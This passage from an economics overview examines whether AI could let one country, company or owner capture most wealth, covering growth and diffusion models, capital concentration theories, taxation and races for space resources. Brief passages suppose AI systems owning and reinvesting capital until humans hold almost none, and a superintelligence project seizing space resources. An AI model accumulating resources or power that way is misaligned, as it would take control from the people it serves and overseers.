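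Even 90% of output would not necessarily let a country coerce a nuclear power. The American economy is already more than ten times the size of Russia's. Davidson's essay deliberately leaves out military responses, but a country that saw itself being outgrown would have the same reason to attack early as the declining side in Powell's model. If the leader avoided a war, it might make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space before others caught up.

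### Whether one company could do it

Davidson also thinks it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first have to gain a monopoly on the best AI. It might do this by being the first to automate AI research, then using its better algorithms to attract investment and buy most of the world's chips. It might also lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its rivals. With a secure monopoly, it would control almost all of the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality.

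A company with an early lead in AI would still lack factories and machines. Davidson estimates that the world's physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, or four years of world output. Spending $1 trillion a year would not buy close to half of that, so the company would need machines that build more machines. If it started with $1 trillion worth of machines and their value doubled nine times, it would have $512 trillion worth. To reach that total within nine months, before a rival caught up in AI, its capital would have to double every month.

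Nine doublings would take nine years at the one-year doubling time that Davidson expects just after AGI. He later decided that the relevant AI was a more advanced one, which would exist after AI had rapidly improved its own software, and this makes faster doubling more plausible. But the calculation assumes that everyone else's capital stays the same. If their capital doubled once in that time, the company would need a tenth doubling.

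A company can refuse sales that would help its competitors more easily than a country can, because one management makes the decisions. But it couldn't build so much so quickly without other companies. A supplier like ASML could demand a large share of the profits or wait a few months for a rival AI company to make a better offer. The government would also have a strong reason to step in, since the company could use its factories to make weapons. As Christiano argued about dominant firms, others might confiscate the company's assets before it was strong enough to resist.

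### Combining growth and diffusion in one model

Davidson's equation leaves out diffusion, so it can't show when a lead grows faster than rivals can copy it. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), by an economist at RAND, includes both the growth of a lead and diffusion in a model of two competing blocs. A companion RAND post with the same title gives the motivation. Past leads such as Britain's in machinery and America's in semiconductors eroded, but rivals that catch up in the quality of their AI may not catch up economically. Two blocs might have equally good AI while one has far more chips to run it on.

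The model tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower. The technology gap, *x*, measures the difference in how good their technology is. The deployment gap, *z*, measures the difference in how widely they use AI in the economy. The hardware gap, *h*, covers the chips, data centres and energy that AI needs. A fourth gap, in income per person, *y*, depends on the other three. All four are logarithms, so 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much.

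The leader begins with a temporary advantage. Once that has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

- change in *x* = λx · *x* + β · (*z* or *h*, whichever is smaller)
- change in *z* = ρ · *x* + λz · *z* − τ · (the amount by which *z* exceeds *h*, if any)
- change in *h* = μ · *y* + λh · *h*

Each λ is the rate at which a gap would grow or shrink if the other gaps had no effect on it. A negative λ means the gap shrinks, as it does when a follower copies the leader. At −0.14, for example, it halves in about five years. A positive λx means that better technology helps the leader improve its technology still faster, and the follower can't copy quickly enough to offset this. The model uses a positive λx to represent self-improving AI.

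The other numbers measure how the gaps affect each other. The leader learns how to improve its AI by using it more widely (β), and better AI leads to wider use (ρ). A shortage of hardware limits deployment (τ), and extra income pays for more hardware (μ).

### How a lead can grow without self-improving AI

Two of Sytsma's example scenarios show how a lead can grow or fade when every λ is negative. In one, the "scaling wall" scenario, λx and λz are both −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. A deployment gap of 1 maintains a technology gap of 0.05/0.25 = 0.2, which in turn maintains a deployment gap of only 0.2 × 0.1/0.25 = 0.08. The lead fades because this is only 8% of the original deployment gap.

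In the "development flywheel" scenario, the gaps fade almost as quickly by themselves, with both λs at −0.2, but β and ρ are 0.9. A deployment gap of 1 now maintains a technology gap of 4.5, which would maintain a deployment gap of about 20. The lead therefore grows even though rivals copy quickly. In general, if both λs are negative and hardware is plentiful, a lead grows when

βρ > λxλz

The left side is 0.005 and the right side 0.0625 in the scaling wall scenario, compared with 0.81 and 0.04 in the flywheel scenario.

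If the leader has too little hardware to deploy as much AI as it wants, the loop runs through income instead. Higher income pays for hardware, which allows more deployment, which improves the technology and raises income again. If investment in other capital adjusts quickly and the gaps would otherwise fade, a lead grows when

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

A hardware shortage can therefore protect a lead, because the richer bloc can afford to relieve its shortage faster, but it can also limit a lead. In Sytsma's "stable gap" scenario, βρ is 0.08 and λxλz is 0.0225, so the lead would grow if hardware were plentiful. When hardware is scarce, the second condition applies, and its two sides are 0.01 and 0.015, so the lead slowly fades. Which condition applies can change as a bloc builds more data centres or runs out of power for them.

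### What the simulations found

Most of these numbers are unknown, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values. The runs covered four initial leads, from 3 to 24 months, and either fast or slow investment in other capital. The table gives the results after 20 years for the shortest and longest leads.

| Initial advantage | Investment | Lead fades (%) | Lead grows, but income gap is under 100-fold (%) | Income gap reaches 100-fold (%) |
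|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 |

Across all the combinations, the lead faded in 20% to 24% of runs, and the leader became at least 100 times as rich per person in 39% to 62%. A longer initial advantage made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded. In the runs where the lead grew but stayed below 100-fold, the leader was only about 30% richer on average after 20 years.

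Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) had self-improving AI, and these took about ten years on average. Another 80 reached it more slowly through investment in hardware, and only two did so through the flywheel alone. The flywheel was rare because the leader usually runs short of hardware as it deploys more AI, and the weaker loop through income then takes over. Under Sytsma's assumptions, about 86% of runs without self-improving AI would meet the flywheel condition if hardware stayed plentiful.

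### Why these shares are not probabilities

Sytsma gave every value within a chosen range the same chance of being drawn. This is a reasonable way to explore a model, but the values may not be equally likely in the real world. For λx, the range runs from −0.3 to 0.5, which sets the chance of self-improving AI at five in eight before any simulation is run.

That choice largely determines the headline result. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of them (roughly 78%) reached a 100-fold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 82 (about 5%) did. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of self-improving AI but accepted all the other ranges would therefore expect a 100-fold gap in about 13% of cases instead of about half.

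The upper limit of 0.5 is very uncertain. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software becomes twice as efficient every six months, then assumes that automated research makes this progress four times as fast. He counts half of software progress towards the technology gap and assumes that a quarter of the extra speed remains after rivals copy the advances, which gives about 0.53. Estimates of how much algorithms contribute to AI progress give some support to the one-half figure, but the quarter is an assumption. If only a tenth remained, the limit would be about 0.2.

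The estimate also assumes that only the leader has automated AI research. Because λx stays constant throughout each run, this advantage lasts for 20 years in the model. If the follower automated its own research a few months later, the leader might lose this advantage long before the gap became extreme.

The ranges for β and ρ are even less certain. They run from 0 to 1 because there is no historical evidence about how strongly AGI deployment would improve the technology, or the reverse. The simulations help show which assumptions matter most, but they provide very little evidence about how likely a winner-take-all outcome is.

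### Acting after the gap has opened

Sytsma also tested two policies the follower could use to resist once the leader is five times as rich. One, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder for the leader to build more computing capacity. The other, "ecosystem containment", limits how widely other countries use the leader's AI, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchases. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each policy prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20.

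| Policy | Strength | Success with self-improving AI (%) | Success without self-improving AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0 | 30.1 |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2 | 67.5 |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5 | 92.8 |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3 | 9.6 |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6 | 14.5 |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8 | 19.3 |

With self-improving AI, even strong denial usually only delayed the 100-fold gap, by an average of 1.3 years. Without self-improving AI, strong denial nearly always prevented the gap. But the percentages in the last column come from only about 80 runs, so they are less precise than they look.

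The policies do poorly against self-improving AI partly because Sytsma assumed they would have small effects. Medium denial lowers λx by only 0.04, while λx can be as high as 0.5, so the technology usually remains self-improving. A policy that stopped the leader from automating AI research at all, or helped the follower automate it too, would have a much larger effect.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The simulations support this best for self-improving AI, where strong denial prevented a 100-fold gap about a quarter of the time if the follower acted early enough. Without self-improving AI, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, and strengthening the policy made a large difference.

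The model doesn't cover how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income per person could impose these policies. The follower would need to control something the leader could not replace, such as lithography machines or a scarce mineral, or have allies who did. Cutting off a richer rival's chip supply could also provoke retaliation, which the model leaves out.

### What the model leaves out

The equations assume that the same forces apply however large the gaps become, so the most extreme gaps in the simulations are the least reliable. Because the gaps are logarithms, each doubling of a gap squares the ratio between leader and follower, taking it from 2 to 4, then to 16 and then to 256. Sytsma notes that if a follower could catch up more easily as the gap widened, fewer leads would keep growing, and those that did would eventually level off at a large size.

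Another simplification is that AI can replace human labour perfectly. Sytsma finds that a decisive economic advantage is still possible without this assumption. But as long as human work remains important, extra AI deployment raises output by less, which weakens the feedback. Human work would be especially important in the scenario Davidson describes, where American AI needs German workers.

The model includes no trade in goods, no alliances and no political response within either bloc. It also assumes that companies and governments can deploy AGI reliably, without serious accidents or loss of control. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, challenges that assumption, arguing that accidents and misuse could set back the country that developed AI first so much that a better-prepared country overtakes it. Suppose that AI lets two countries grow by 10% a year, but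 accidents reduce the leader's growth by three percentage points and the follower's by one. A leader that starts 20% ahead would lose its lead in about ten years.

Believing in a decisive advantage could be dangerous even if the belief is wrong. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that an all-out race driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage would itself threaten American security. In RAND's podcast about the paper, *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger adds that such a race depends on expectations about the future, which leaves a lot of room for misunderstanding.

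Sytsma does not claim that a bloc with a decisive economic advantage could coerce its rival, or that the world would be worse off. The follower's income might keep rising while the gap widened, as in Davidson's equation. The 100-fold gap is in average income per person. If the two blocs had equal populations, the leader would receive 99% of their combined income, but a few owners might keep nearly all of it, or millions of people might share it.

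## Who ends up owning land, energy and machines

Who receives the income of the richer bloc in Sytsma's model depends on the share that goes to land, energy and machines rather than work, and on who owns them. Suppose land earns 90% of all income. If every family owns an equal plot, incomes are almost equal, but if one family owns all the land, it receives that entire 90%. Prices, saving and luck can move an economy from equal ownership towards ownership by one family without anyone using force.

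### How much income goes to a fixed factor

A fixed factor is an input to production, such as land, whose supply nobody can increase. In an economy that makes everything with land and machines, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily producers can replace one with the other. If rents rise 1% relative to the cost of machines, producers use about 0.5% less land per machine when σ is 0.5, and about 2% less when σ is 2.

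Economists often use a production function in which σ stays constant. If land starts with a share *s* of income and the number of machines grows *G*-fold, land's new share is

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) · *G*^*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

The table starts with land earning 10 out of a total income of 100, and then multiplies the number of machines by 100.

| σ | Total income | Land's share (%) | Landowners' income | Machine owners' income | Earnings per machine (start = 100) |
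|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 917 | 92 | 842 | 76 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 6,310 | 10 | 631 | 5,679 | 63 |
| 2 | 8,281 | 1 | 91 | 8,190 | 91 |

When σ is 0.5, machines are of little use without more land, and total income can never exceed 1,000 however many machines people build. Machine owners have a hundred times as many machines but earn less than before, because their machines compete for the same plots. When σ is 2, land's share falls to 1%, but landowners still earn nine times as much as at the start.

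The last column matters for workers because anyone who does the same work as a machine can earn only what the machine earns, so pay falls in every row. Korinek (2021) makes this argument in a set of slides and has developed it with the economist Joseph Stiglitz. Korinek warns that such pay may be less than a person needs to live on. Output rises while wages fall, so someone else must be receiving the gains. Korinek expects them to go to skilled workers and the owners of existing capital in the short run, and to the owners of land and energy in the long run, because people can build more of almost everything else. The long-run prediction fits the row for σ = 0.5 best. With σ = 2, machine owners receive nearly all the income.

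*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) finds that automation raises the rent on a fixed asset if and only if it lowers total spending on automated goods. Suppose people spend $60 of every $100 on machine-made goods and $40 on land, and the goods become ten times cheaper. If people buy five times as many, they spend only $30 on them and have $70 to bid for the same land. If they buy fifteen times as many, they spend $90 and have only $10 left for land. In the first case, a tenant may be worse off even with the same wage, while a family that owns its home is protected because it would be paying the higher rent to itself.

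The paper also finds that a fixed stock of chips earns a rent only while users want more computation than the chips can deliver, so the rent may not last. Someone who buys up chips hoping for permanent scarcity could end up owning idle machines.

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel, puts natural resources' share of world income at about 5%. That is much lower than in the distant past, and they see few signs of a recovery. The low share does not show that σ is above 1, because fertiliser, better seeds and taller buildings have made each acre more productive, which has the same effect in the formula as adding land. If land became 100 times as productive while machines also grew a hundredfold, land's share would stay at 10% whatever the value of σ. The future share therefore depends partly on whether AI improves the use of land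 as quickly as it multiplies machines. Trammell and Patel presume that the share will approach 100% if people eventually fill the world with solar panels and robot factories, but think it could stay low for a long time before that.

### When machines no longer need workers

The same formula applies to people, whose number also grows slowly, and the machines they work with. Suppose wages are 60% of income and the number of machines grows a hundredfold. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines, is 0.5, labour's share of income rises to 99% because there are too few workers to run the machines. If σ is 2, labour's share falls to 13%.

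Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Hammers lose value when there are too few workers to use them, so when wealthy people accumulated capital, they pushed its returns down and wages up. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been an easy substitute for labour, at least in the United States. But they think that once AI lets machines do every kind of work or supply a close substitute for it, adding machines will no longer make workers scarce, and nearly all income will go to the machines' owners.

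*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) is more cautious about the evidence, noting that economists dispute the value of this elasticity and that it may not be a stable property of an economy. The past estimates also come from machines that needed operators, so they are good evidence that capital accumulation used to correct itself but little evidence about machines that run without them.

Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. In the example with σ = 2, wages end up 4.6 times as high but make up only 13% of income. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers labour's share once σ between workers and AI is above 1, but it lowers wages only once σ is above about 3, if other capital stays the same. Trammell and Patel accept that wages might become very high in absolute terms, but their claim about concentration would hold even if every worker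 became richer.

The current distribution of wealth suggests who would own the machines at the start. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Ownership of public companies is more unequal still. The richest 1% of households own 54% of the stock that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. About half of the wealth of the poorest half of Americans is in property, usually their homes, which contribute almost nothing to making robots or computers. Much of a house's value comes from the building and from being near other people. The price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which is more like the land that a solar farm might need.

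These figures imply that a shift from wages to capital income would make incomes much more unequal even if nobody's share of the capital changed. As an illustration, Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at 0.95 if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63. Even a Gini of 0.95 is far from one person owning everything, which would require some fortunes to keep growing faster than others.

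### Differences in saving

Suppose two equal fortunes both earn 10% a year. One owner reinvests 90% of the income and the other reinvests 60%, so the fortunes grow at 9% and 6%. If growth compounds continuously, the ratio of the two fortunes after *t* years is *e*^(0.03*t*), and after a century the first owner has about 95% of the combined wealth. The first owner has taken nothing from the second, who is about 400 times richer than at the start.

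Over a century, deaths, divorces and bad investments could interrupt a family's saving. But if robots that build robots raised the return to 100% a year, the same difference in saving would produce the same division in ten years. Trammell and Patel expect returns many times higher than 5% after full automation, which would leave much less time for such interruptions.

Frank Ramsey guessed in 1928 that the thrifty would end up with everything and the others at subsistence. Becker confirmed a version of this in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980). In his model, households live forever, can't borrow, and differ in patience. Suppose one household will save if it earns more than 3% a year, and all the others will save only if they earn more than 5%. While the return is 4%, the patient household saves and the others spend their savings. As the patient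 household adds capital, the return falls towards 3%, which gives the others even less reason to save. In the only steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and the rest live on their wages.

Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved a stronger result for a continuous-time version of the model in *On Ramsey's conjecture*. From any starting distribution, the most patient household owns everything after a finite time. In discrete time, as in Becker's model, some economies never settle down in this way.

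Becker's result doesn't depend on automation. Workers and machines still depend on each other in his model, so labour's share of income can stay high while one household acquires all the capital. The check that Trammell and Patel describe therefore limits the value of a monopoly on capital but doesn't prevent one from forming. If wages also fell to zero, households without capital would have no income.

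No family has come close to owning everything, and one plausible reason is that owners die. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2019) models people who accumulate wealth during their lives but leave none of it to their children. Because fortunes keep growing and disappearing, the distribution of wealth stabilizes. Automation makes the distribution more unequal, because greater demand for capital raises its return and lets fortunes grow faster while they last.

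In Moll and colleagues' model, the incomes of people with the same wage follow a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very high incomes. The thickness of the tail equals α, capital's share of income after depreciation, so the top 1% of such a group receives a fraction 0.01^(1 − α) of the group's income. This is 4% when capital's share is 30%, 25% when it is 70%, and 63% when it is 90%. Automation then leads to severe concentration among many owners, and it approaches winner-take-all only as capital's share approaches 100%. Moll and colleagues acknowledge that it is extreme to assume people leave nothing to their children, though the assumption that households live forever is also extreme.

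### Inheritance and private investments

Trammell and Patel expect the future to look more like Becker's model. Today, children from poor families can work their way up, and heirs who squander a fortune can find a job. Without wages, children's wealth would depend almost entirely on what their parents pass on, and a family that spent its capital could hardly ever recover. Trammell and Patel also expect more owners to use trusts that stop descendants from spending the money quickly. Longer lives would have a similar effect by delaying inheritance. Charitable foundations could also outgrow other holders. American foundations have to pay out 5% of their assets a year, which would barely slow the growth of a foundation earning 100% a year.

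Rich investors may also earn more on each dollar. Many fast-growing companies are private, and judging one takes expensive research. If the research costs $1 million a year, it takes 0.1% of a $1 billion fortune but 10% of a $10 million one. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They think the share may keep rising, because more of a company's value now lies in technology that outsiders can't easily assess. A company also has less reason to sell shares to the public if most people have little money to invest.

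AI could counter this by making companies easier to value and small savings easier to pool. An investment fund open to everyone could spread the $1 million cost of research over millions of savers. How much private investments concentrate wealth therefore depends partly on financial law. Differences in saving rates would still affect concentration even if everyone earned the same return.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* shows that ownership depends heavily on saving. Its main finding on ownership assumes that owners reinvest all their returns, which the paper describes as an extreme case, not a central estimate. Real owners spend money on houses, divorces and philanthropy. But the richest can spend lavishly and still reinvest nearly everything, and Trammell and Patel note that the rich have historically saved a larger share of their income than others.

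### Fair bets that leave one owner

Capital can become concentrated even if the total is fixed and everyone has the same habits and opportunities. In the yard-sale model, which the physicist Anirban Chakraborti proposed in 2002, people trade in pairs. A coin toss decides who overpays in each trade, and the overpayment is a fraction of the poorer trader's wealth.

Suppose A has 90 units of wealth, B has 10, and each bet is for 10% of the poorer party's wealth. If B wins once and then loses once, it goes from 10 to 11 to 9.9. If B loses first, it goes from 10 to 9 to 9.9. Each bet is fair, since B's expected wealth stays at 10, but each pair of one win and one loss leaves B 1% poorer. A few lucky sequences make B much richer, but most make it poorer. A can survive a much longer losing streak, because 1 unit is a tenth of B's wealth and only a ninetieth of A's.

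Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition*, report a proof that in a large population such bets eventually leave one person with everything. A flat tax on wealth prevents this if the government returns the money in equal shares. People with below-average wealth then gain from the tax, those with above-average wealth lose, and the distribution of wealth stabilizes. If the bets are fair, any tax rate above zero keeps one person from ending up with everything.

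The tax rate must be higher if wealth also improves a trader's odds. Boghosian and colleagues add a bias, ζ, that favours the richer trader more strongly the larger the gap between the two. If the tax rate, τ, is at least as high as ζ, no single holder keeps a significant share of the total. If it is lower, one holder ends up with a share of 1 − τ/ζ. With a tax of 1% and a bias of 2%, that holder has half of all wealth and everyone else divides the rest. If the richer trader instead has a fixed advantage however small the gap, the model can jump straight to one owner.

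In Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and Wang (2016), in *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange*, the largest holder's share *c* changes at the rate

*c*(ζ(1 − *c*) − τ)

This equation also describes the saving example, in which wealth grows, if the gap in growth rates replaces ζ. Suppose one holder's fortune grows faster than everyone else's, and a flat wealth tax funds equal payments to everyone without changing how much anyone saves. If the gap is 3 percentage points, a 1% tax holds the largest share to 67%, and a 3% tax prevents one holder from pulling away. If returns rose to 100% and the gap to 30 points, the 3% tax would leave that holder with 90%. Tax rates that would disperse wealth today might therefore do little after full automation.

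The yard-sale model is weaker evidence about real markets than this equation might suggest. It contains no production or wages. *The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails Near Wealth Condensation Criticality* (2020) points out that it also rules out debt, although many people owe more than they own. Its traders also bet on fair coin tosses, which a careful investor would refuse. An investor following the Kelly rule, which sets stakes to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, would stake nothing on them.

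Trammell and Patel use the Kelly rule to argue that attitudes to risk also determine who ends up with most of the wealth. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, investors who roughly follow the rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything, because more cautious investors' wealth grows too slowly and bolder investors eventually lose too much. This source of concentration would disappear if AI advisers gave everyone the same advice. If the best advice went to those who could pay most for it, richer investors would have better odds, as in the version with ζ.

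### Replies to Trammell and Patel

The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that capital would ever take all income. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that this could happen only if machines were perfect substitutes for people in everything, or if capital grew without limit relative to labour. The second requires the return on an extra machine to stay above what savers demand plus depreciation, however many machines there are. If savers want 3% a year and machines lose 30% of their value a year, an extra machine must always produce more than 33% of its price each year. Otherwise investment stops adding to the stock of machines, perhaps with capital's share of income at 70% or 80%.

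Albrecht attributes most of the 30% figure to newer machines making old ones obsolete, but the same progress also makes the next machines easier to afford, if their output keeps its value. Suppose a machine costs $100 and produces $20 a year, so it fails the 33% test. If the price of an equally good machine falls by a quarter each year, it will cost about $56 after two years, and $20 is 36% of that. Shortages of land or energy are a better reason to expect an upper limit, and Albrecht mentions land too. But in such a shortage, the income might go to landowners instead of workers.

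Whether capital receives 70% or 100% of income matters a great deal to people who live on wages, but less to the claim about concentration. Even at 70%, if people owned capital in the same proportions as American households own public stock, the richest 1% would receive 38% of all income just from their capital.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions but finds the assumptions very unlikely. They assume that humans will keep control, that the law will protect human property at any scale, and that AI systems will not own capital themselves. Mowshowitz also cites the technology writer Ben Thompson, who finds it odd that an AI with such fantastic abilities would still obey human owners and property law as now understood.

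The third assumption is especially important because owners save at different rates. An AI that owned property and wanted nothing for itself could reinvest everything it earned. If it and a human owner who reinvested 90% started with the same amount and earned 100% a year, compounded continuously, the AI would have 95% of their combined wealth after about 29 years. In Becker's terms, the AI would be the most patient household. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects humans' share of capital to fall to roughly zero for reasons like this, and because AI systems would know more than human investors about new kinds of capital. This would concentrate ownership in AI systems as a group, but that group could be millions of competing owners or a single one.

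### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel conclude that a steeply progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. Albrecht replies that such a tax would hurt workers while they still earn wages. If savers insist on 4% after tax and the government takes half of all capital income, investment falls until capital earns 8% before tax. In a standard model in which capital receives a third of income, σ is 1 and machines don't wear out, this means 65% less capital and 29% lower wages. If total income was 100 before the tax, workers' wages would fall from 67 to 47. Even if the government gave workers all 12 of the revenue, they would have only 59.

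Albrecht adds that Trammell and Patel's prediction requires capital to accumulate readily, while their tax works best if it doesn't. A worldwide agreement would stop capital from moving to another country but would not stop owners from saving less.

Albrecht's argument depends on savers refusing to accept anything below a fixed return. In Moll and colleagues' model, the supply of capital responds less strongly to returns, so owners would bear part of the tax. Some owners also save for power or status and might save almost as much at a lower return. Once wages are close to zero, a person with no other income gains from any payment. Albrecht's objection is therefore most convincing for the transition, which he thinks could last for decades.

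Trammell and Patel agree that the tax would slow growth. Suppose capital earns 10% and owners reinvest 90% of what they keep. A 10% tax on their income leaves growth at 8.1%, and a 50% tax cuts it to 4.5%. If the government pays out all the revenue and people spend it, the 50% tax pays them five times as much at first, but after about 45 years the 10% tax pays them more each year. The best tax for raising the incomes of people without capital may therefore be much lower than the best tax for keeping ownership dispersed.

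Zvi mainly wants people without capital to be able to live well, and expects a very small tax to be enough. The first table supports that expectation when σ is 2, because total income grows 83-fold and 1.2% of it, shared equally, would pay everyone the original average income. When σ is 0.5, the same payment would take 11% of total income. But neither tax would do much to disperse ownership, and Zvi accepts that great wealth can turn into political power.

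A tax on consumption would discourage saving less than a tax on capital would. Tom Holden, another economist whom Zvi quotes, argues that differences in consumption matter more than differences in wealth. In a note added to their essay, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat tax on consumption, paid out equally, would be efficient in an economy driven by capital. But it would still allow complete concentration of capital in the long run, because an owner who reinvests everything pays nothing until the money is spent. Zvi raises a related objection to the economist Tyler Cowen's proposal to tax things such as health care and well-located homes. Only humans buy these, so the tax would help AIs that own capital pull ahead.

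Trammell and Patel also suggest taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones. This may discourage saving less than taxing people during their lifetimes, because people care more about their own future than about their heirs'. The tax would raise little if owners stopped dying, as Zvi expects in such a future. A minimum rate of spending, which they also suggest, would directly limit the advantage of the most patient owners. Zvi thinks it would cause enormous waste, and it would be hard to define spending, because owners could call almost any investment consumption.

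### Capital flight and the limits of a land tax

Machines are hard to move across borders, but investors can put new money in any country. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If the investor puts all new money into the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about eight years at a 5% return, or about seven months at a 100% return. Trammell and Patel also expect factories that need no workers to be able to operate almost anywhere, including in space and international waters.

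Zvi says, as a rule of thumb and without figures, that wealthy people mostly put up with high income taxes but leave when a government taxes their wealth. He thinks the major powers could enforce a worldwide tax if they wanted to, since they can control capital flows and pressure smaller countries. The United States applied similar pressure in 2010, when it threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America if they hid American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. Such pressure would be harder to apply to a tax haven that had attracted enough capital to outgrow the countries threatening it.

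Owners can't move land to avoid a tax, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. If a bare plot rents for $1,000 a year and the government takes $800, the landlord can't raise the rent to cover the tax, because the tenant was already paying as much as anyone would offer. At an interest rate of 5%, the plot's price falls from $20,000 to $4,000, so whoever owns it when the government announces the tax bears the loss. In practice, the value of land is hard to separate from that of the buildings or irrigation on it, and taxing those improvements would discourage people from making them.

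But a land tax can't raise more than land earns. If natural resources receive 5% of income, taxing away all their rent raises 5% of income and leaves income from machines untaxed. Trammell and Patel therefore support taxing land but don't think it would be enough to contain inequality. Urban land would add to the revenue, but it would add less if businesses no longer needed to be near workers and could move to cheaper sites.

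How much this limit matters depends on σ. In the first table, a land tax could raise at most 1% of income when σ is 2, and machine owners receive nearly everything else. When σ is 0.5, the tax could raise up to 92%, enough to pay everyone more than eight times the original average income without driving any capital abroad. If Korinek is right that land and energy will be scarce in the long run, most income would come from things that governments can tax without reducing their supply, provided landowners do not control the government.

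## Races for resources that nobody yet owns

A land tax needs a government with authority over the land. Most of the energy and raw material that future technology could reach is in space, where no government has that authority and almost nothing is owned. Whoever takes these resources first does not have to outbid or rob anyone, and might keep them long after losing the lead that let them get there first.

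### How a temporary lead could become a permanent share

Davidson argues in an essay for Forethought that a leading country could claim resources nobody yet owns, such as the Sun's energy. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth, so capturing all of it could raise output about a billionfold if raw materials did not run short. He also mentions the high seas and patents, but both are much smaller in scale.

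A lead that rests only on better technology tends to fade. Suppose a country produces 90% of world output because its technology is ahead. It will eventually reach the limits of what technology can do, and other countries will catch up. But if it has claimed 90% of the Solar System's resources by then, it can keep a 90% share of output even when everyone has the same technology.

In this example, claims are proportional to economic size, so they lock in a lead without enlarging it. If the first to arrive in space has an advantage, a country with 60% of world output might take more than 90% of the resources. The race itself would push a moderate lead towards winner-take-all only in that case, which Davidson finds plausible but leaves as an open question. Other countries might resist if they expected the leader to become strong enough to dominate them, though the leader might reassure them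 with a credible promise to respect their sovereignty.

*How to make the future better* extends the worry to a single company. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds a coercive step, which it calls speculative, in which the first project to build superintelligence seizes resources in space and stops others from following. The coercion lies in keeping later arrivals away, since landing on an empty asteroid coerces nobody.

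### The arithmetic of a head start

Suppose two parties send machines into space to build copies of themselves from local material. Each party's equipment doubles at the same regular intervals, and each claims resources in proportion to its equipment. As with growth on Earth, a head start of *n* doublings keeps one party's equipment 2ⁿ times as large as the other's, so that party ends up with 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ + 1) of the resources.

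| Head start (doublings) | Leader's equipment relative to follower's | Leader's final share (%) | Cut in doubling time that lets the follower draw level (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 67 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 times | 89 | 7 |
| 5 | 32 times | 97 | 11 |
| 7 | 128 times | 99.2 | 15 |

If equipment doubles every month, a three-month head start yields 8/9 of everything, and a seven-month head start yields over 99%. If it doubles every year, the same shares require head starts of three and seven years.

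These shares assume that both parties' equipment doubles equally fast, that neither interferes with the other, and that nothing limits how much a party may claim. The last column relaxes the first assumption, using figures from a reader's comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Each side starts with a billion kilograms of equipment, and there are 10²³ kilograms of material to claim, roughly the mass of Mercury. Taking half of that requires about 45 doublings. A follower might improve on the leader's design, and if its machines copy themselves 7% faster, it can make up a three-doubling delay over that many doublings. But a leader with 7% faster machines would also finish about three doublings ahead without any head start.

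The post is about a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar panels orbiting the Sun. In its model, after about 36 years, a small head start gives the first mover about five times as much energy as its rival, or 83% of their combined total. Once panels power the making of more panels, their area grows about 80-fold in four years. A rival that noticed only then would have to invest $40 billion to match the first mover's initial $500 million. The post suggests that building and launching so much equipment might take too long, but the money alone, less than two years of NASA's budget, would not stop a large state.

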